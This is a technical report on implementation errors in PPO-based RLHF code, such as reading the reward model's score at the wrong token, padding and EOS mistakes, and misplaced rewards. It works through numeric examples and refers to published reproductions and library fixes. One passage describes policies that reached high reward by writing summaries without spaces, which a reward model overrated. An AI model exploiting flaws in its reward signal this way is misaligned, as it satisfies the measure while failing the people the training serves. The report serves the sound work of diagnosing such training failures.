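# Implementation errors in PPO-based RLHF that change what the policy optimizes

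## How PPO turns a score for a whole answer into a signal for each token

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answer they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model rates highly. Many early systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm, for this last stage. OpenAI applied it to language models in 2019.

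A preference concerns a whole answer, while PPO adjusts the model token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). To turn one into the other, the code assigns the score to a position, subtracts a penalty, skips filler and rescales the result. An error in any of these steps rarely crashes the program. Training continues, but towards a different goal from the one in the documentation. In *Lecture 4* of the course built on his RLHF textbook, Lambert attributes the hardest bugs to wrong masks and out-of-date stored values in this code rather than to the mathematics.

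### Four models and one objective

The policy, π, is the language model being trained. The reference model, ρ, is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, when it had usually already been trained to imitate human-written answers (supervised fine-tuning).

The reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, the score r(x,y). Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, build it from the fine-tuned language model by adding a fresh output layer, and train it on pairs of answers by minimizing

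−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ),

where σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between two scores enters this loss, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

PPO adds a value model, which reads the prompt and an unfinished answer and predicts how much reward is still to come. Huang and colleagues initialize it with the reward model's weights so that its first predictions are not random. Lambert calculates that, for a 7-billion-parameter policy in 16-bit precision, the policy, reference, reward and value models each take about 14 GB of memory, or 56 GB in total before any gradients.

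The objective that nearly all later work repeats comes from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ).

PPO maximizes the average of R over prompts from a dataset and answers sampled from π. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π to ρ, a measure of how much the two distributions differ, and β sets how heavily R penalizes it. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty preserves some randomness in the policy and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their writing-style tasks, where human raters judged only style, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

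This objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and define

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ ρ(y) exp( r(y)/β ).

Solving this for r(y) and substituting into the average of R gives

average R = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Suppose ρ gives two possible answers a probability of one half each, their scores are 2.0 and 1.8, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy then gives the higher-scoring answer odds of e² to 1, or 88% to 12%. Halving β raises the odds to e⁴ to 1, about 55 to 1.

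Three properties of this formula help in finding errors. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the optimal policy, because the constant cancels in Z. Doubling every score has the same effect on that policy as halving β. At the optimum, every answer has the same R, equal to β log Z, because differences in the penalty cancel differences in score. In the example above, the likelier answer gets 2.0 − 0.1 × log(0.881/0.5) = 1.943, and the other gets 1.8 − 0.1 × log(0.119/0.5) = 1.943.

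Ziegler and colleagues used the formula to check how close PPO came to the optimal policy. On a task with a known reward function, they sampled many continuations from ρ and reweighted them by exp(r/β) to estimate the reward the optimal policy would get. After 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, PPO's reward was well below this estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap. The comparison works only at small KL, because estimating the reward of a policy further from ρ would take too many samples.

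### One answer, from text to update

Let the prompt be "Describe the weather" and the sampled answer "Sunny and warm", followed by the EOS token with which the model ends an answer. Take each word as one token. The example sets β = 0.1 and a sampling temperature of 1, and it comes from some way into training, when π and ρ already differ. The other settings are the ones Huang and colleagues use, which are also the defaults in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used open library: γ = 1, λ = 0.95 and a clip range of 0.2. (Both take β = 0.05. The doubled value here makes for rounder numbers.)

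**Tokenizing and padding.** The tokenizer turns text into integers. GPT-2's turns "usually, he would" into 23073, 11, 339, 561. A batch is a rectangular array, so shorter sequences need padding. Huang and colleagues pad prompts on the left, so every answer starts in the same column, and fill the space after an answer's EOS token with a special padding token. In the example, the answer has room for six tokens, and two padding tokens follow EOS. The mask is 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, with 1 for the answer's tokens, including EOS, and 0 for padding.

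**Log-probabilities.** The code runs the prompt and answer through both the policy and the reference model. The output at each position is a distribution over the next token, so the code shifts the outputs by one place to look up the log-probability of each sampled token. It stores these values and keeps them fixed while PPO trains on this batch.

**The reward array.** The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The code can therefore split the penalty across tokens, subtracting β times each token's log-ratio from that token's reward. It adds the score, here 2.0, to the reward of the last token in the answer.

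| | Sunny | and | warm | EOS | pad | pad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| log π | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −0.3 | – | – |
| log ρ | −1.4 | −0.4 | −2.0 | −0.6 | – | – |
| Log-ratio | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | – | – |
| KL term (−β × log-ratio) | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 1.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Value V | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | – | – |
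| δ | 0.16 | −0.09 | 1.02 | −0.23 | – | – |
| Advantage | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0 | 0 |

The log-ratio for "and" is negative because the policy now gives that token a lower probability than the reference model does, so the token receives a small bonus. This is normal, since an estimate of the KL divergence at a single token can be negative even though the divergence itself cannot.

The reward row sums to 1.86, which equals the stated objective, 2.0 − 0.1 × 1.4. A correct reward array always sums to R(x,y).

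Real runs show the same pattern. Huang and colleagues plot one completion with a score of 4.50 at EOS and only small KL terms before it. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) works through the calculation with GPT-2's log-probabilities. Three answer tokens start with log-ratios of zero, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model, and after one gradient step the log-ratios could be −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351. The post prints the penalty as plus β times the log-ratio, but the objective requires a minus, so copying the example would reproduce the sign error.

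The sum is correct only because the discount factor, γ, is 1. In games and robotics, a γ slightly below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that this has no justification here because the score judges the completion as a whole. With γ = 0.99 and an answer of 53 tokens, the maximum in Huang and colleagues' runs, the first token would receive only 59% of the score. Discounting would also favor shorter answers when the score is positive and longer ones when it is negative.

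**Advantages.** Nearly all the reward sits on the last token, though the earlier words presumably earned much of it. The value model spreads the credit. For each token the code computes how far the outlook changed once that token was in place:

δₜ = rewardₜ + γ V(next position) − V(this position).

V in the table is the prediction made just before each token, and it counts as zero after EOS. Before "warm" the model predicted 1.1 and after it 2.2, so "warm" gets δ = −0.08 + 2.2 − 1.1 = 1.02. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) then works backwards from the end of the answer and adds to each δ a shrunken copy of the advantage that follows:

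Aₜ = δₜ + γλ Aₜ₊₁.

EOS has an advantage of −0.23. The advantage of "warm" is 1.02 + 0.95 × (−0.23) = 0.80, that of "and" is −0.09 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.67, and that of "Sunny" is 0.16 + 0.95 × 0.67 = 0.80. The token "and" made the expected result slightly worse, but its advantage is positive because what followed went better than predicted. EOS has a negative advantage because the value model predicted 2.2 for the unfinished answer and ending it yielded only 1.97. From this one sample, PPO will make stopping after "warm" a little less likely.

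The parameter λ sets how much the advantages rely on the value model. At λ = 1, the predictions at later positions cancel out, and each advantage is the reward that followed minus V, here 0.86, 0.70, 0.79 and −0.23. That estimate is noisy because it depends on everything the policy sampled afterwards. At λ = 0, each advantage is the token's own δ, which is steadier but inherits every error in V. On long answers, λ = 0.95 is closer to λ = 0 in its effect than it looks. Over 53 tokens, the last δ has a weight of 0.95⁵², about 7%, in the first token's advantage, so the score affects that advantage mostly through the value model.

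**The clipped update.** Policy gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, change the weights in the direction that makes a token more probable, in proportion to its advantage. PPO usually takes several such steps on each batch (four passes, in both Ziegler and colleagues' runs and Huang and colleagues'), and after the first step the policy no longer matches the one that produced the answers. The code therefore computes for each token a ratio, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability at the time of sampling, and maximizes

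min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × A ).

The denominator is the recent policy that wrote the answer. It is easy to confuse with the reference model, which enters only through the KL penalty. Here is how the example might stand after a few steps:

| | Sunny | and | warm | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log π at sampling | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| log π now | −0.75 | −0.4 | −1.5 | −0.55 |
| Ratio | 1.28 | 1.11 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
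| Ratio × A | 1.024 | 0.742 | 0.594 | −0.179 |
| Clipped ratio × A | 0.957 | 0.742 | 0.641 | −0.184 |
| Still has a gradient? | no | yes | yes | no |

"Sunny" has a positive advantage and is already more than 20% more likely, so the minimum picks the clipped term, which is constant, and the token contributes no gradient. EOS has a negative advantage and its probability has already fallen below the lower limit, so it contributes no gradient either. The probability of "Warm" has also fallen below the lower limit, but its advantage is positive, so the minimum picks the unclipped term and the gradient pushes the probability back up.

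The code averages these quantities over the positions that the mask keeps. It also trains the value model with a squared-error loss. The target at each position is the advantage plus the old prediction, which gives 1.80, 1.87, 1.90 and 1.97. Many implementations also whiten the advantages before the update by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation, but the example leaves this out.

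### Moving the optimum or disturbing the training

A deviation from this procedure can change which policy is best according to the code, or it can leave that policy the same but make training slower or less stable. It is the first kind if perfect optimization of what the code computes would yield a different policy. "Perfect" here means unlimited samples, small enough steps and a value model that has learned to predict exactly.

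The settings γ and λ look alike in the code, but only γ changes what the policy optimizes. A γ below 1 makes the weight of the score depend on the answer's length, and more training doesn't correct this. Lowering λ doesn't change the optimum because, with an exact value model, each later δ averages to zero given the preceding tokens, so every λ produces the same advantage on average.

The effect of errors in the value model depends on λ. Subtracting from the reward any quantity that depends only on the text so far leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Lambert explains that the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so pushing them all up by the same amount has no effect. At λ = 1, therefore, even a useless value model only adds noise. At λ = 0.95, the advantage also includes the value model's predictions for later positions, so its mistakes bias the update. This bias is temporary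 if the value model is still learning. If a bug gives it wrong targets for the whole run, the bias persists, and the error is one of those that move the optimum.

To a first approximation, clipping is harmless on this test. Every batch starts with all ratios at 1, where the clipped and unclipped expressions have the same gradient. Clipping limits how much one batch can change the policy, and a policy that can't improve further stays the same with or without clipping.

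The clearest documented disturbance comes from the optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes. PyTorch and TensorFlow place a small stabilizing constant differently in the formula for the Adam optimizer, and at the same setting PyTorch takes larger steps early in training. Hugging Face compared the two on identical data. After two epochs, PyTorch's version had clipped ratios 4.4 times as often and moved the policy about six times as far, measured by approximate KL. The effect was worse for the larger GPT-2 XL than for GPT-2, and in one GPT-2 XL run the KL from the reference model rose to 17.5. The optimizer difference doesn't change R but can still make a run end badly, so whether an error changes R doesn't indicate how severe it is.

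Some faulty updates are not the gradient of any function, so they have no effective objective to compare with the stated one. The test still works if we put π* into the formulas as coded and check whether the expected update is zero. It should be, because at π* all answers to a prompt earn the same R, so an exact value model predicts every return without error and the correct advantage is zero at every token. If the expected update is not zero, training will move the policy away from π* even if it starts there.

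The two kinds of error also look different in training metrics. A disturbance tends to cause spikes, stalls or a high rate of clipping, and a smaller learning rate or more data often helps. An error that moves the optimum may produce smooth curves. Hugging Face's documentation for its trainer advises users to watch the logged average of score minus KL penalty, which should keep rising. This check is useful but limited, because the same code trains the policy and computes the metric, so the metric can keep rising even when a mistake affects both. OpenAI's flipped-sign bug from 2019, discussed in a later section, is an extreme example of an error that moves the optimum.

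Bad text is not proof of a bug either. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, the KL climbed to around 50 and 85, and the policy wrote summaries without spaces between words. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred these summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Yet both runs reached a higher R than the others, so they did well by the stated objective. The code correctly maximized that objective, but the reward model overrated such text.

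### The code in question

This report refers often to a few codebases. OpenAI released lm-human-preferences with Ziegler and colleagues' paper in 2019 and summarize-from-feedback with its work on summarization in 2020. Hugging Face published a reproduction of the first in 2023, and Huang and colleagues reproduced the second in 2024. Both reproductions list the details they had to match. Three libraries are in general use: TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. Hugging Face maintains TRL. According to *TRL v1.0* (2026), it now covers more than 75 training methods, and its PPO trainer, in the library's experimental section, follows the 2024 reproduction. OpenRLHF began as a tool for RLHF, and verl became popular later for training on tasks whose answers a program can check. These libraries also run group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which, unlike PPO, has no value model. GRPO samples several answers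 to each prompt and gives every token of an answer the same advantage, which is the answer's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

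## Reading the reward model's score at the wrong token

A reward model built from a language model outputs an array with one number for every position in the prompt and answer, although the weather example showed only a single score of 2.0. The code has to pick one entry and write it into the reward array, where the positions are numbered differently. Either step can be off by one or more positions, and a wrong entry looks like any other number.

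### One trained output per answer

The layer that produces the score applies the same weights at every position, so every token gets a score. Each score depends only on the text up to that token. The score at "warm" therefore depends on the prompt and "Sunny and warm", but not on whether the answer then stops. Huang and colleagues compute the training loss from the score at EOS alone. Training still changes the other scores because they share weights with the one at EOS, but the loss doesn't directly fit them to human preferences.

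Huang and colleagues print these numbers for a summary written by a 1-billion-parameter policy and scored by a reward model of the same size. The numbers for the first six tokens lie between −7.04 and −4.47. The summary ends as follows:

| Token | Number |
|---|---|
| leave | −4.63 |
| me | −3.93 |
| alone | −1.83 |
| ? | 0.24 |
| EOS | 0.65 |

The summary's score is 0.65. Code that reads one position too early gets 0.24, and code that reads two positions too early gets −1.83. The second error lowers the score by 2.48 points, about one and a half times the standard deviation of the 1-billion-parameter reward models' scores on the validation data (1.66). These figures come from a single summary, but the scores before EOS were almost all negative for every policy and reward model examined.

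The minus signs mean little, because the scale is shifted so that human-written summaries average zero at EOS, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Reading one token early would be harmless if it always lowered the score by 0.41 points. But the gap depends on the text, as the jump of 2.07 between "alone" and the question mark shows, so reading the score at the wrong token can change how answers rank.

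The reward model's outputs at tokens it wasn't trained to score still carry some information, since its weights are a useful initialization for the value model. A policy trained on scores read at the wrong token may therefore improve for a while, which makes the error harder to notice.

Reading the score at EOS is a convention. EOS or another token can work if PPO reads the position that the reward model's training loss used. In a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *When training Llama for sequence classification, should the final token be an EOS?*, a user asks about the library's description of its scoring class, which mentions only "the last token", and guesses that EOS should be left off. One reply notes that Llama was never trained for this class, so the pretrained model doesn't determine the choice. Huang and colleagues cite a remark by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that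 OpenAI's newer systems use a special token just for the reward.

### The lookup under five conditions

Huang and colleagues find EOS by searching for the first padding token and subtracting one. The table applies this rule to the weather example. The prompt, "Describe the weather", takes up positions 0 to 2, and the answer has room for six tokens. The reward model in the example was trained at EOS. All the numbers in the last column are invented except the 2.0 at EOS.

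| Condition | Row of tokens | First padding | Position read | Token read | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Describe the weather Sunny and warm EOS pad pad | 7 | 6 | EOS | 2.0 |
| EOS doubles as padding | Describe the weather Sunny and warm EOS EOS EOS | 6 | 5 | warm | −0.5 |
| No padding present | Describe the weather Sunny and warm with a light | none | −1, the last | light | −2.7 |
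| Prompt padded on the left | pad Describe the weather Sunny and warm EOS pad pad | 0 | −1, the last | pad | −1.1 |
| Subtraction forgotten | Describe the weather Sunny and warm EOS pad pad | 7 | 7 | pad | −1.1 |

**EOS doubles as padding.** Some models, including GPT-2, come without a padding token (Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page), so many people use EOS instead. The search for padding then stops at the real EOS, and the code reads the score at the token before it. The reward model's output there was not trained, so the policy is rewarded for ending on tokens where that output happens to be high. In the summary printed above, the question mark would add about two points, because without it the code would read −1.83 at "alone". Emitting EOS does not raise the score, because the output at the last token is the same whether or not EOS follows.

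If the reward model was trained with the same lookup, it learned to produce its score at the last word, so reading the score there matches training. The score still doesn't depend on whether the answer ended.

Code usually finds the first padding token with argmax, which returns 0 when there is no padding. Subtracting one to get the token before the padding then gives index −1, which in Python means the last element. This is the right token if the answer exactly fills its space and ends in EOS. If the length limit cut the answer off, the code reads the score at the end of an unfinished phrase, such as "with a light". Scores before EOS are nearly always negative, so this penalizes answers that run on, but unevenly, and the policy can reduce the penalty by ending on cut-off phrases that score higher. Huang and colleagues avoid this by giving answers without EOS a fixed score of −1.

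When the prompt is padded on the left, the first padding token is at position 0, so the index just before it is −1, which selects the last position in the sequence. If all the padding were on the left, that position would hold the EOS token and the score would happen to be correct. But in PPO, shorter answers are also padded on the right, so the code reads the score at a padding token. That score can still depend on the whole answer, but the reward model wasn't trained to score at that position.

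Code that uses the index of the first padding token without subtracting one reads the score at the padding token after EOS. Subtracting two would read it at "warm", the same token that subtracting one gives when EOS doubles as padding.

A published script by vwxyzjn, the username of the 2024 paper's first author, applies argmax minus one to the whole row. This script, last updated in March 2024, scores the policies' answers one at a time, so the row normally ends in EOS and the wrapped index happens to be correct. If it scored several answers in a batch, the shorter ones would have padding in the last column. A later script from May 2024, also by vwxyzjn, searches only the part after the prompt and returns the full row length if it finds no padding. These changes remove both sources of −1 for ordinary answers. For a cut-off answer, the script still returns the score at the last token, and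 the caller must replace that score.

### Left padding when the lookup is right

Left padding can change the reward model's score even when the code reads it at the right token. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position, which is why its documentation recommends padding on the right. If a prompt follows five padding tokens and the code counts them when assigning positions, the prompt's first token gets the vector for the sixth position.

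The fix is to count only real tokens when numbering positions. In their earlier blog post on OpenAI's 2019 code, Huang and colleagues run a padded example through OpenAI's TensorFlow version and Hugging Face's transformers library. With corrected position numbers, the outputs at the real tokens agree to about four significant digits or better. For example, one entry is −35.28693 in one version and −35.2869 in the other.

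In practice, the side on which sequences are padded still changes the score slightly. The 2024 paper trains reward models on sequences padded on the right, while PPO needs prompts padded on the left. For the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, scores under the two kinds of padding differed by an average of −0.000544 on the supervised fine-tuning data. The paper calls this negligible, and the standard deviation of scores on the validation data at this model size was about 1.9. Larger differences of opposite sign can cancel in an average, so this figure shows that the overall shift is small but does not limit the error on any one answer. The May 2024 script prints the scores of four summaries under both kinds of padding, which would reveal such differences.

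### What OpenAI's code read

OpenAI's 2019 code reads the score at the last position instead of searching for the last non-padding token. In the style tasks, each prompt has 64 tokens and each answer has 24, so the code reads position 88. But before scoring, it cuts the answer at a period between tokens 16 and 24 and fills the rest with padding, so the last position is often a padding token.

This is probably not an error, although it resembles the one in the table. In the example Huang and colleagues print from OpenAI's code, two padding tokens have the same outputs as the real token before them. Those are next-word outputs, not rewards, but if the code carries rewards forward in the same way, the last position holds the reward for the last real token. The lookup is also part of the reward model, so training and PPO both use it.

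A port of this code that reads the last position of a shortened answer may not return the score for the answer's last real token. In the transformers version of the same example, the outputs match OpenAI's at the real tokens but not at the padding tokens. One entry is −26.9 and −27.2 at the two padding tokens, where OpenAI's code gives −35.3. The padding in the transformers version comes before the text, so the comparison isn't exact.

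OpenAI's 2020 summarization code searches for the end of the answer, but the two reproductions differ on which token's score it reads. According to the 2023 blog post, the code reads the reward model's score at "the index before the EOS token", while the 2024 paper reports that it reads the score at the EOS token itself.

The 2024 account is more likely to be correct. It describes how the 2020 script fills the positions after EOS with padding, so "first padding minus one" gives the position of EOS. The blog post's wording would fit this account if "EOS" was a mistake for "padding". The 2024 paper also came from a reproduction of the 2020 system, whereas the blog post mentions that system only in passing.

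The choice of token at which the score is read may not matter for OpenAI's own results, because a reward model trained and used at the last word would also be consistent. But it matters for anyone who loads a reward model from one codebase into another.

### Reward models trained at several positions

Some open reward models don't have a single trained position at all. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial for CarperAI's trlX library, prints reward model code that sets the padding token to EOS and compares two answers column by column. Suppose the preferred answer is "Sunny and warm" and the rejected one is "Rain":

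| | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Sunny | and | warm | EOS |
| Rejected | Rain | EOS | EOS (filler) | EOS (filler) |
| In the loss? | yes | yes | yes | no |

The code finds the first EOS in each answer, at columns 6 and 4, and uses the later one as the end of both. It averages the preference loss from the first column where the answers differ up to, but not including, that end. This trains the reward model to score "Sunny" above "Rain", "and" above EOS, and "warm" above a padding token. A comment in the code reads "Only backprop on last value before padding", but the loss uses all three columns.

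The reported score for the preferred answer comes from the last column in the range, here "warm". If the preferred answer were the shorter one, its score would come from EOS or from the filler after it. The loss includes EOS only for the shorter answer in each pair, so a PPO program that loads this reward model and reads at EOS would use a score that was never trained on longer answers. A misreading is probably still less harmful here than in Huang and colleagues' models, because training also compared scores at many positions before the end.

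This code spread to DeepSpeed-Chat, Microsoft's RLHF codebase. Chen quotes the DeepSpeed-Chat reward model in *a better practice to define reward model with huggingfaces transformers*, and its opening comment credits the trlX file. The quoted version also sets the model's padding token to EOS. It has a setting for the number of padding tokens at the beginning because, according to another comment, Meta's OPT models always start a sequence with one. Without this setting, a search for the first padding token would stop at position 0 on every OPT sequence.

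### Fixes in transformers

Many people use a transformers class whose name ends in ForSequenceClassification as their reward model. These classes put a small output layer on a language model and find the last token automatically. For a long time, the lookup assumed padding on the right.

One version chose which token's score to read by counting the real tokens in the row and subtracting one. On "pad Describe the weather Sunny and warm EOS pad pad", this gives 7 − 1 = 6, which is the position of "warm" when counting from zero, while EOS is at position 7. The result is too early by the number of padding tokens on the left.

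Longer padding makes the result worse. Huang and colleagues give prompts 512 positions, so one of their examples, which has 449 tokens, needs 63 padding tokens on the left. Answers in their runs have at most 53 tokens, so if they had used this count, the code would have read the score 63 positions before the answer's last token, which is always inside the prompt. A left-to-right model's output there can't depend on anything the policy wrote. The answer could affect its score only through its length, because each extra token moves the reading one position further along the prompt. PPO would then train the policy to write answers of whatever length gets a high score.

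*Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* (Rocketknight1, January 2025) changed the lookup, first for Google's Gemma models and then for the whole family of classes. The new version picks the rightmost token that isn't padding, which is EOS when there is padding on either side or both, and the last token when there is no padding.

One class kept the old count for another 17 months, until Sun's *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* corrected it in June 2026. Sun described the class's results under left padding before the fix as "silently wrong logits and loss" and wrote that it was the last class of this kind with the old count.

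The current lookup still works only if the padding token is set correctly. If EOS doubles as padding, the rightmost token that isn't padding is "warm", as before. If the tokenizer pads with a new token but the model's settings name a different one, the code treats the padding as text and reads the score at the end of the row. Chen therefore recommends copying the tokenizer's padding token ID into the model's settings. If no padding token is set, current versions raise an error when given more than one sequence at a time. The quickest way to clear the error is to set EOS as the padding token, but then the score is again read at the last word.

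### Writing the score into the reward array

After reading the correct score, the code must add it to the reward of the correct token. The reward array lines up with the shifted log-probabilities, so in the weather example EOS is at position 6 in the text but at position 5 in the reward array. Code that uses 6 for both puts the score in the first padding slot.

The effect depends on how the code handles padding. If it multiplies the rewards by the mask before computing advantages, it removes the score and leaves only the KL penalty, so the rewards in the example sum to −0.14 instead of 1.86. The best policy is then the reference model, which is where training normally starts. The run shows a flat score and a KL near zero, so this version of the error is fairly easy to notice.

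If the advantage calculation runs across the padding, some of the score gets through. Suppose it sits k positions after the last real token, T. With γ = 1 and no other rewards in the padding, expanding the GAE formula gives

A(T) = KL term − V(T) + λᵏ × score + (1 − λ) × [ V(T+1) + λ V(T+2) + … + λᵏ⁻¹ V(T+k) ].

When the score is k positions late, its direct weight is λᵏ. For λ = 0.95, the weight is 0.95 at one position late, 0.60 at ten and 0.21 at thirty. The rest of the weight goes to the value model's predictions at padding positions, which a correctly masked value loss never trains.

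Many programs set the value predictions at padding positions to zero. The effective objective is then λᵏ × score minus the KL penalty, where k is the number of slots from the answer's last token to the score. If the code always writes the score into the last slot of a fixed-length array, k equals the amount of padding, so the score's weight depends on the answer's length. With 53 slots and λ = 0.95, a score of 2.0 shrinks to 0.43 for a 23-token answer and 1.20 for a 43-token answer. This favors longer answers when the score is positive and shorter ones when it is negative, whereas γ below 1 has the opposite effect.

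With k = 1 and the value model's predictions left as they are, the error can be very hard to notice. If the value model starts as a copy of a reward model trained at EOS, its prediction just after EOS equals the score at the beginning of training. The formula then gives 0.95 × score + 0.05 × score, which is correct. The advantage becomes wrong only as that prediction drifts from the score, by 5% of the drift.

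In the DeepSpeed-Chat bug report *Compute_rewards in PPO*, CZH-THU works through an example with a two-token prompt (101 and 102) and a three-token answer (103 to 105), followed by zeros. The code adds a score of 2.5 at the position that predicts the first zero, but the mask excludes that position from the loss. CZH-THU concludes that the most important reward never reaches the policy and proposes adding it one position earlier.

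The printed numbers support a milder conclusion. Token 105 has an advantage of 0.9477. With the score in its own slot, it would have 2.5039 − 1.5 = 1.0039. The token therefore keeps about 94% of its advantage, because GAE carries the score back from the masked slot. (The example's advantages fit λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, so the score loses about 6% of its direct weight per position instead of 5%.)

The placement also may not be the mistake. In the version Chen quotes, EOS is the padding token. If the same setting applies to the policy's answers, the first zero may be the EOS that the policy chose, in which case the score is already in the correct slot. The faulty line would then be the mask, which removes EOS from the loss. The proposed change would put the score on the last word and leave the decision to stop without a gradient. The issue has no linked fix.

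Placing the score too early is a different problem. A token's advantage counts only rewards from that token onward, so the advantages of later tokens leave out the score. If the 2.0 in the weather example is moved from EOS to "warm", the array still sums to 1.86, so checking the sum won't reveal the error. But the reward from EOS onward is just its KL term, −0.03. The score no longer affects whether the policy stops after "warm" or goes on, although it depends on that choice.

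Other libraries try to avoid counting padding a second time. When shortening an answer, torchtune, a fine-tuning library for PyTorch, cuts after the first stop token, so that token stays just before the padding, according to PyTorch's *truncate_sequence_at_first_stop_token*. Its reward function accepts a separate array of valid prediction positions, as PyTorch's *get_rewards_ppo* documents. NVIDIA's NeMo RL pads everything on the right, including the prompts for generation. One length per row then marks where the real tokens end, according to NVIDIA's *Padding in NeMo RL*.

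## Padding, stopping and cut-off answers

When the score is read at the EOS token, only answers that contain one can be scored. The policy first learns to end its answers during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a poor choice of padding token can interfere with that learning before PPO starts.

### How a model fails to learn to stop

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict each token of a human-written answer from the text before it. The loss should skip padding, so training code commonly drops every token whose ID matches the padding token's. If EOS is also used as the padding token, this drops the real EOS too. For "Sunny and warm EOS pad pad", the loss then covers only "Sunny", "and" and "warm", so it doesn't train the model to output EOS after "warm".

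Huang and colleagues advise against this setup because a model trained this way often doesn't stop writing summary text. Pretraining doesn't teach the model to end a short answer either. As Huang and colleagues explain in the 2023 blog post, it usually joins many documents into one long sequence with EOS between them, so EOS appears at the end of documents but not at the end of short answers. In one sample from the 2024 paper, a base model wrote a one-sentence summary and then began a new Reddit post with a title.

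PPO then starts with a policy that rarely stops. The reference model has the same fault, so the KL penalty discourages the policy from learning to stop. Suppose the reference model gives EOS a probability of 0.1% after a complete summary, and the policy learns to give it 90%. The log-ratio at that token is log 900, or 6.8, so at β = 0.05 the penalty subtracts 0.34 points from the reward for every finished answer. A good score can outweigh that. But PPO can reinforce EOS only after the policy has sampled it, and at 0.1% that happens about once in a thousand complete summaries.

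PPO's own mask may contain the same comparison, in which case EOS gets no gradient. This may have happened in the DeepSpeed-Chat example. Leaving EOS out of the loss also makes PPO more vulnerable to a bad value model. Normally, a value error that pushes all possible next tokens up equally cancels out, but only if every token is in the loss. Without EOS, a value model that predicts too low pushes up every other token, so the probability of EOS falls, while one that predicts too high makes the policy stop sooner.

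The usual fix is a separate padding token. OpenAI's 2019 code used an ID beyond the vocabulary. In transformers, a new padding token for GPT-2 gets ID 50257, one past the end of the model's table of token vectors, so the blog post's code replaces it with token 0 before running the model and uses the mask to hide it. With separate tokens, the final policies in the 2024 paper always learned to end their summaries. Code can also build the loss mask from each answer's recorded length, which works with any padding token.

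### Positions and attention under left padding

Padding also affects the tokens that remain in the loss, so the code has to set both the attention mask and the position indices correctly. The attention mask controls which positions the model can attend to, and the position indices give each token's place in the text.

The 2023 blog post compares both codebases on a padded example, the phrase "usually, he would", with "usually" as the prompt and two padding tokens. OpenAI's code puts the padding after the prompt, while the transformers version puts it before.

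| | OpenAI's layout | Left padding |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | usually, pad, pad, comma, he, would | pad, pad, usually, comma, he, would |
| Attention mask | 1 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 |
| Position by column | 0 1 2 3 4 5 | 0 1 2 3 4 5 |
| Corrected position | 0 1 1 1 2 3 | 0 0 0 1 2 3 |

A token's corrected position is the number of real tokens to its left. In both layouts the four real tokens get positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the model's raw outputs (logits) at those tokens agree. Numbering by column would shift the whole phrase by two under left padding. In OpenAI's layout it would leave "usually" at 0 and move the comma to 3, opening a gap in the middle of the phrase.

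This error is easy to make because the transformers generation function automatically corrects positions for padding, while an ordinary forward pass through GPT-2 numbers every column, including padding, unless the caller supplies positions. The code then samples with one numbering and computes log-probabilities with another. Supplying positions to the generation function as well doesn't fix this, since generation collapsed when that was tried, according to a comment in the blog post's code.

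If each batch is padded to its longest prompt, the size of the error depends on the other prompts in the batch, so the same answer can get a different KL penalty in different batches. Running a sequence alone and then in a padded batch reveals the problem, since the log-probabilities should match up to rounding. Left padding changes little for models with rotary position embeddings, such as the Pythia models in the 2024 paper, because these models use the distances between tokens and left padding shifts all the text equally. Padding between the prompt and answer would still increase the distances between their tokens.

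Without an attention mask, the model treats padding as text. If EOS is also the padding token and the code builds the mask by comparing token IDs with the padding ID, the mask hides real EOS tokens too. In a conversation where EOS closes each turn, the model then can't attend to those end-of-turn markers.

### A fixed score for answers that don't end

Even a well-trained policy sometimes fails to finish its answer. OpenAI's 2019 system had no EOS token, so Ziegler and colleagues checked for a period or newline. A continuation in the style tasks needed a period between tokens 16 and 24, and a summary needed a newline between tokens 55 and 75. For texts that human raters would see, they used rejection sampling to get only samples that passed the check, and cut them at the period or newline. During PPO, they kept samples that failed the check and gave them a fixed score of −1.

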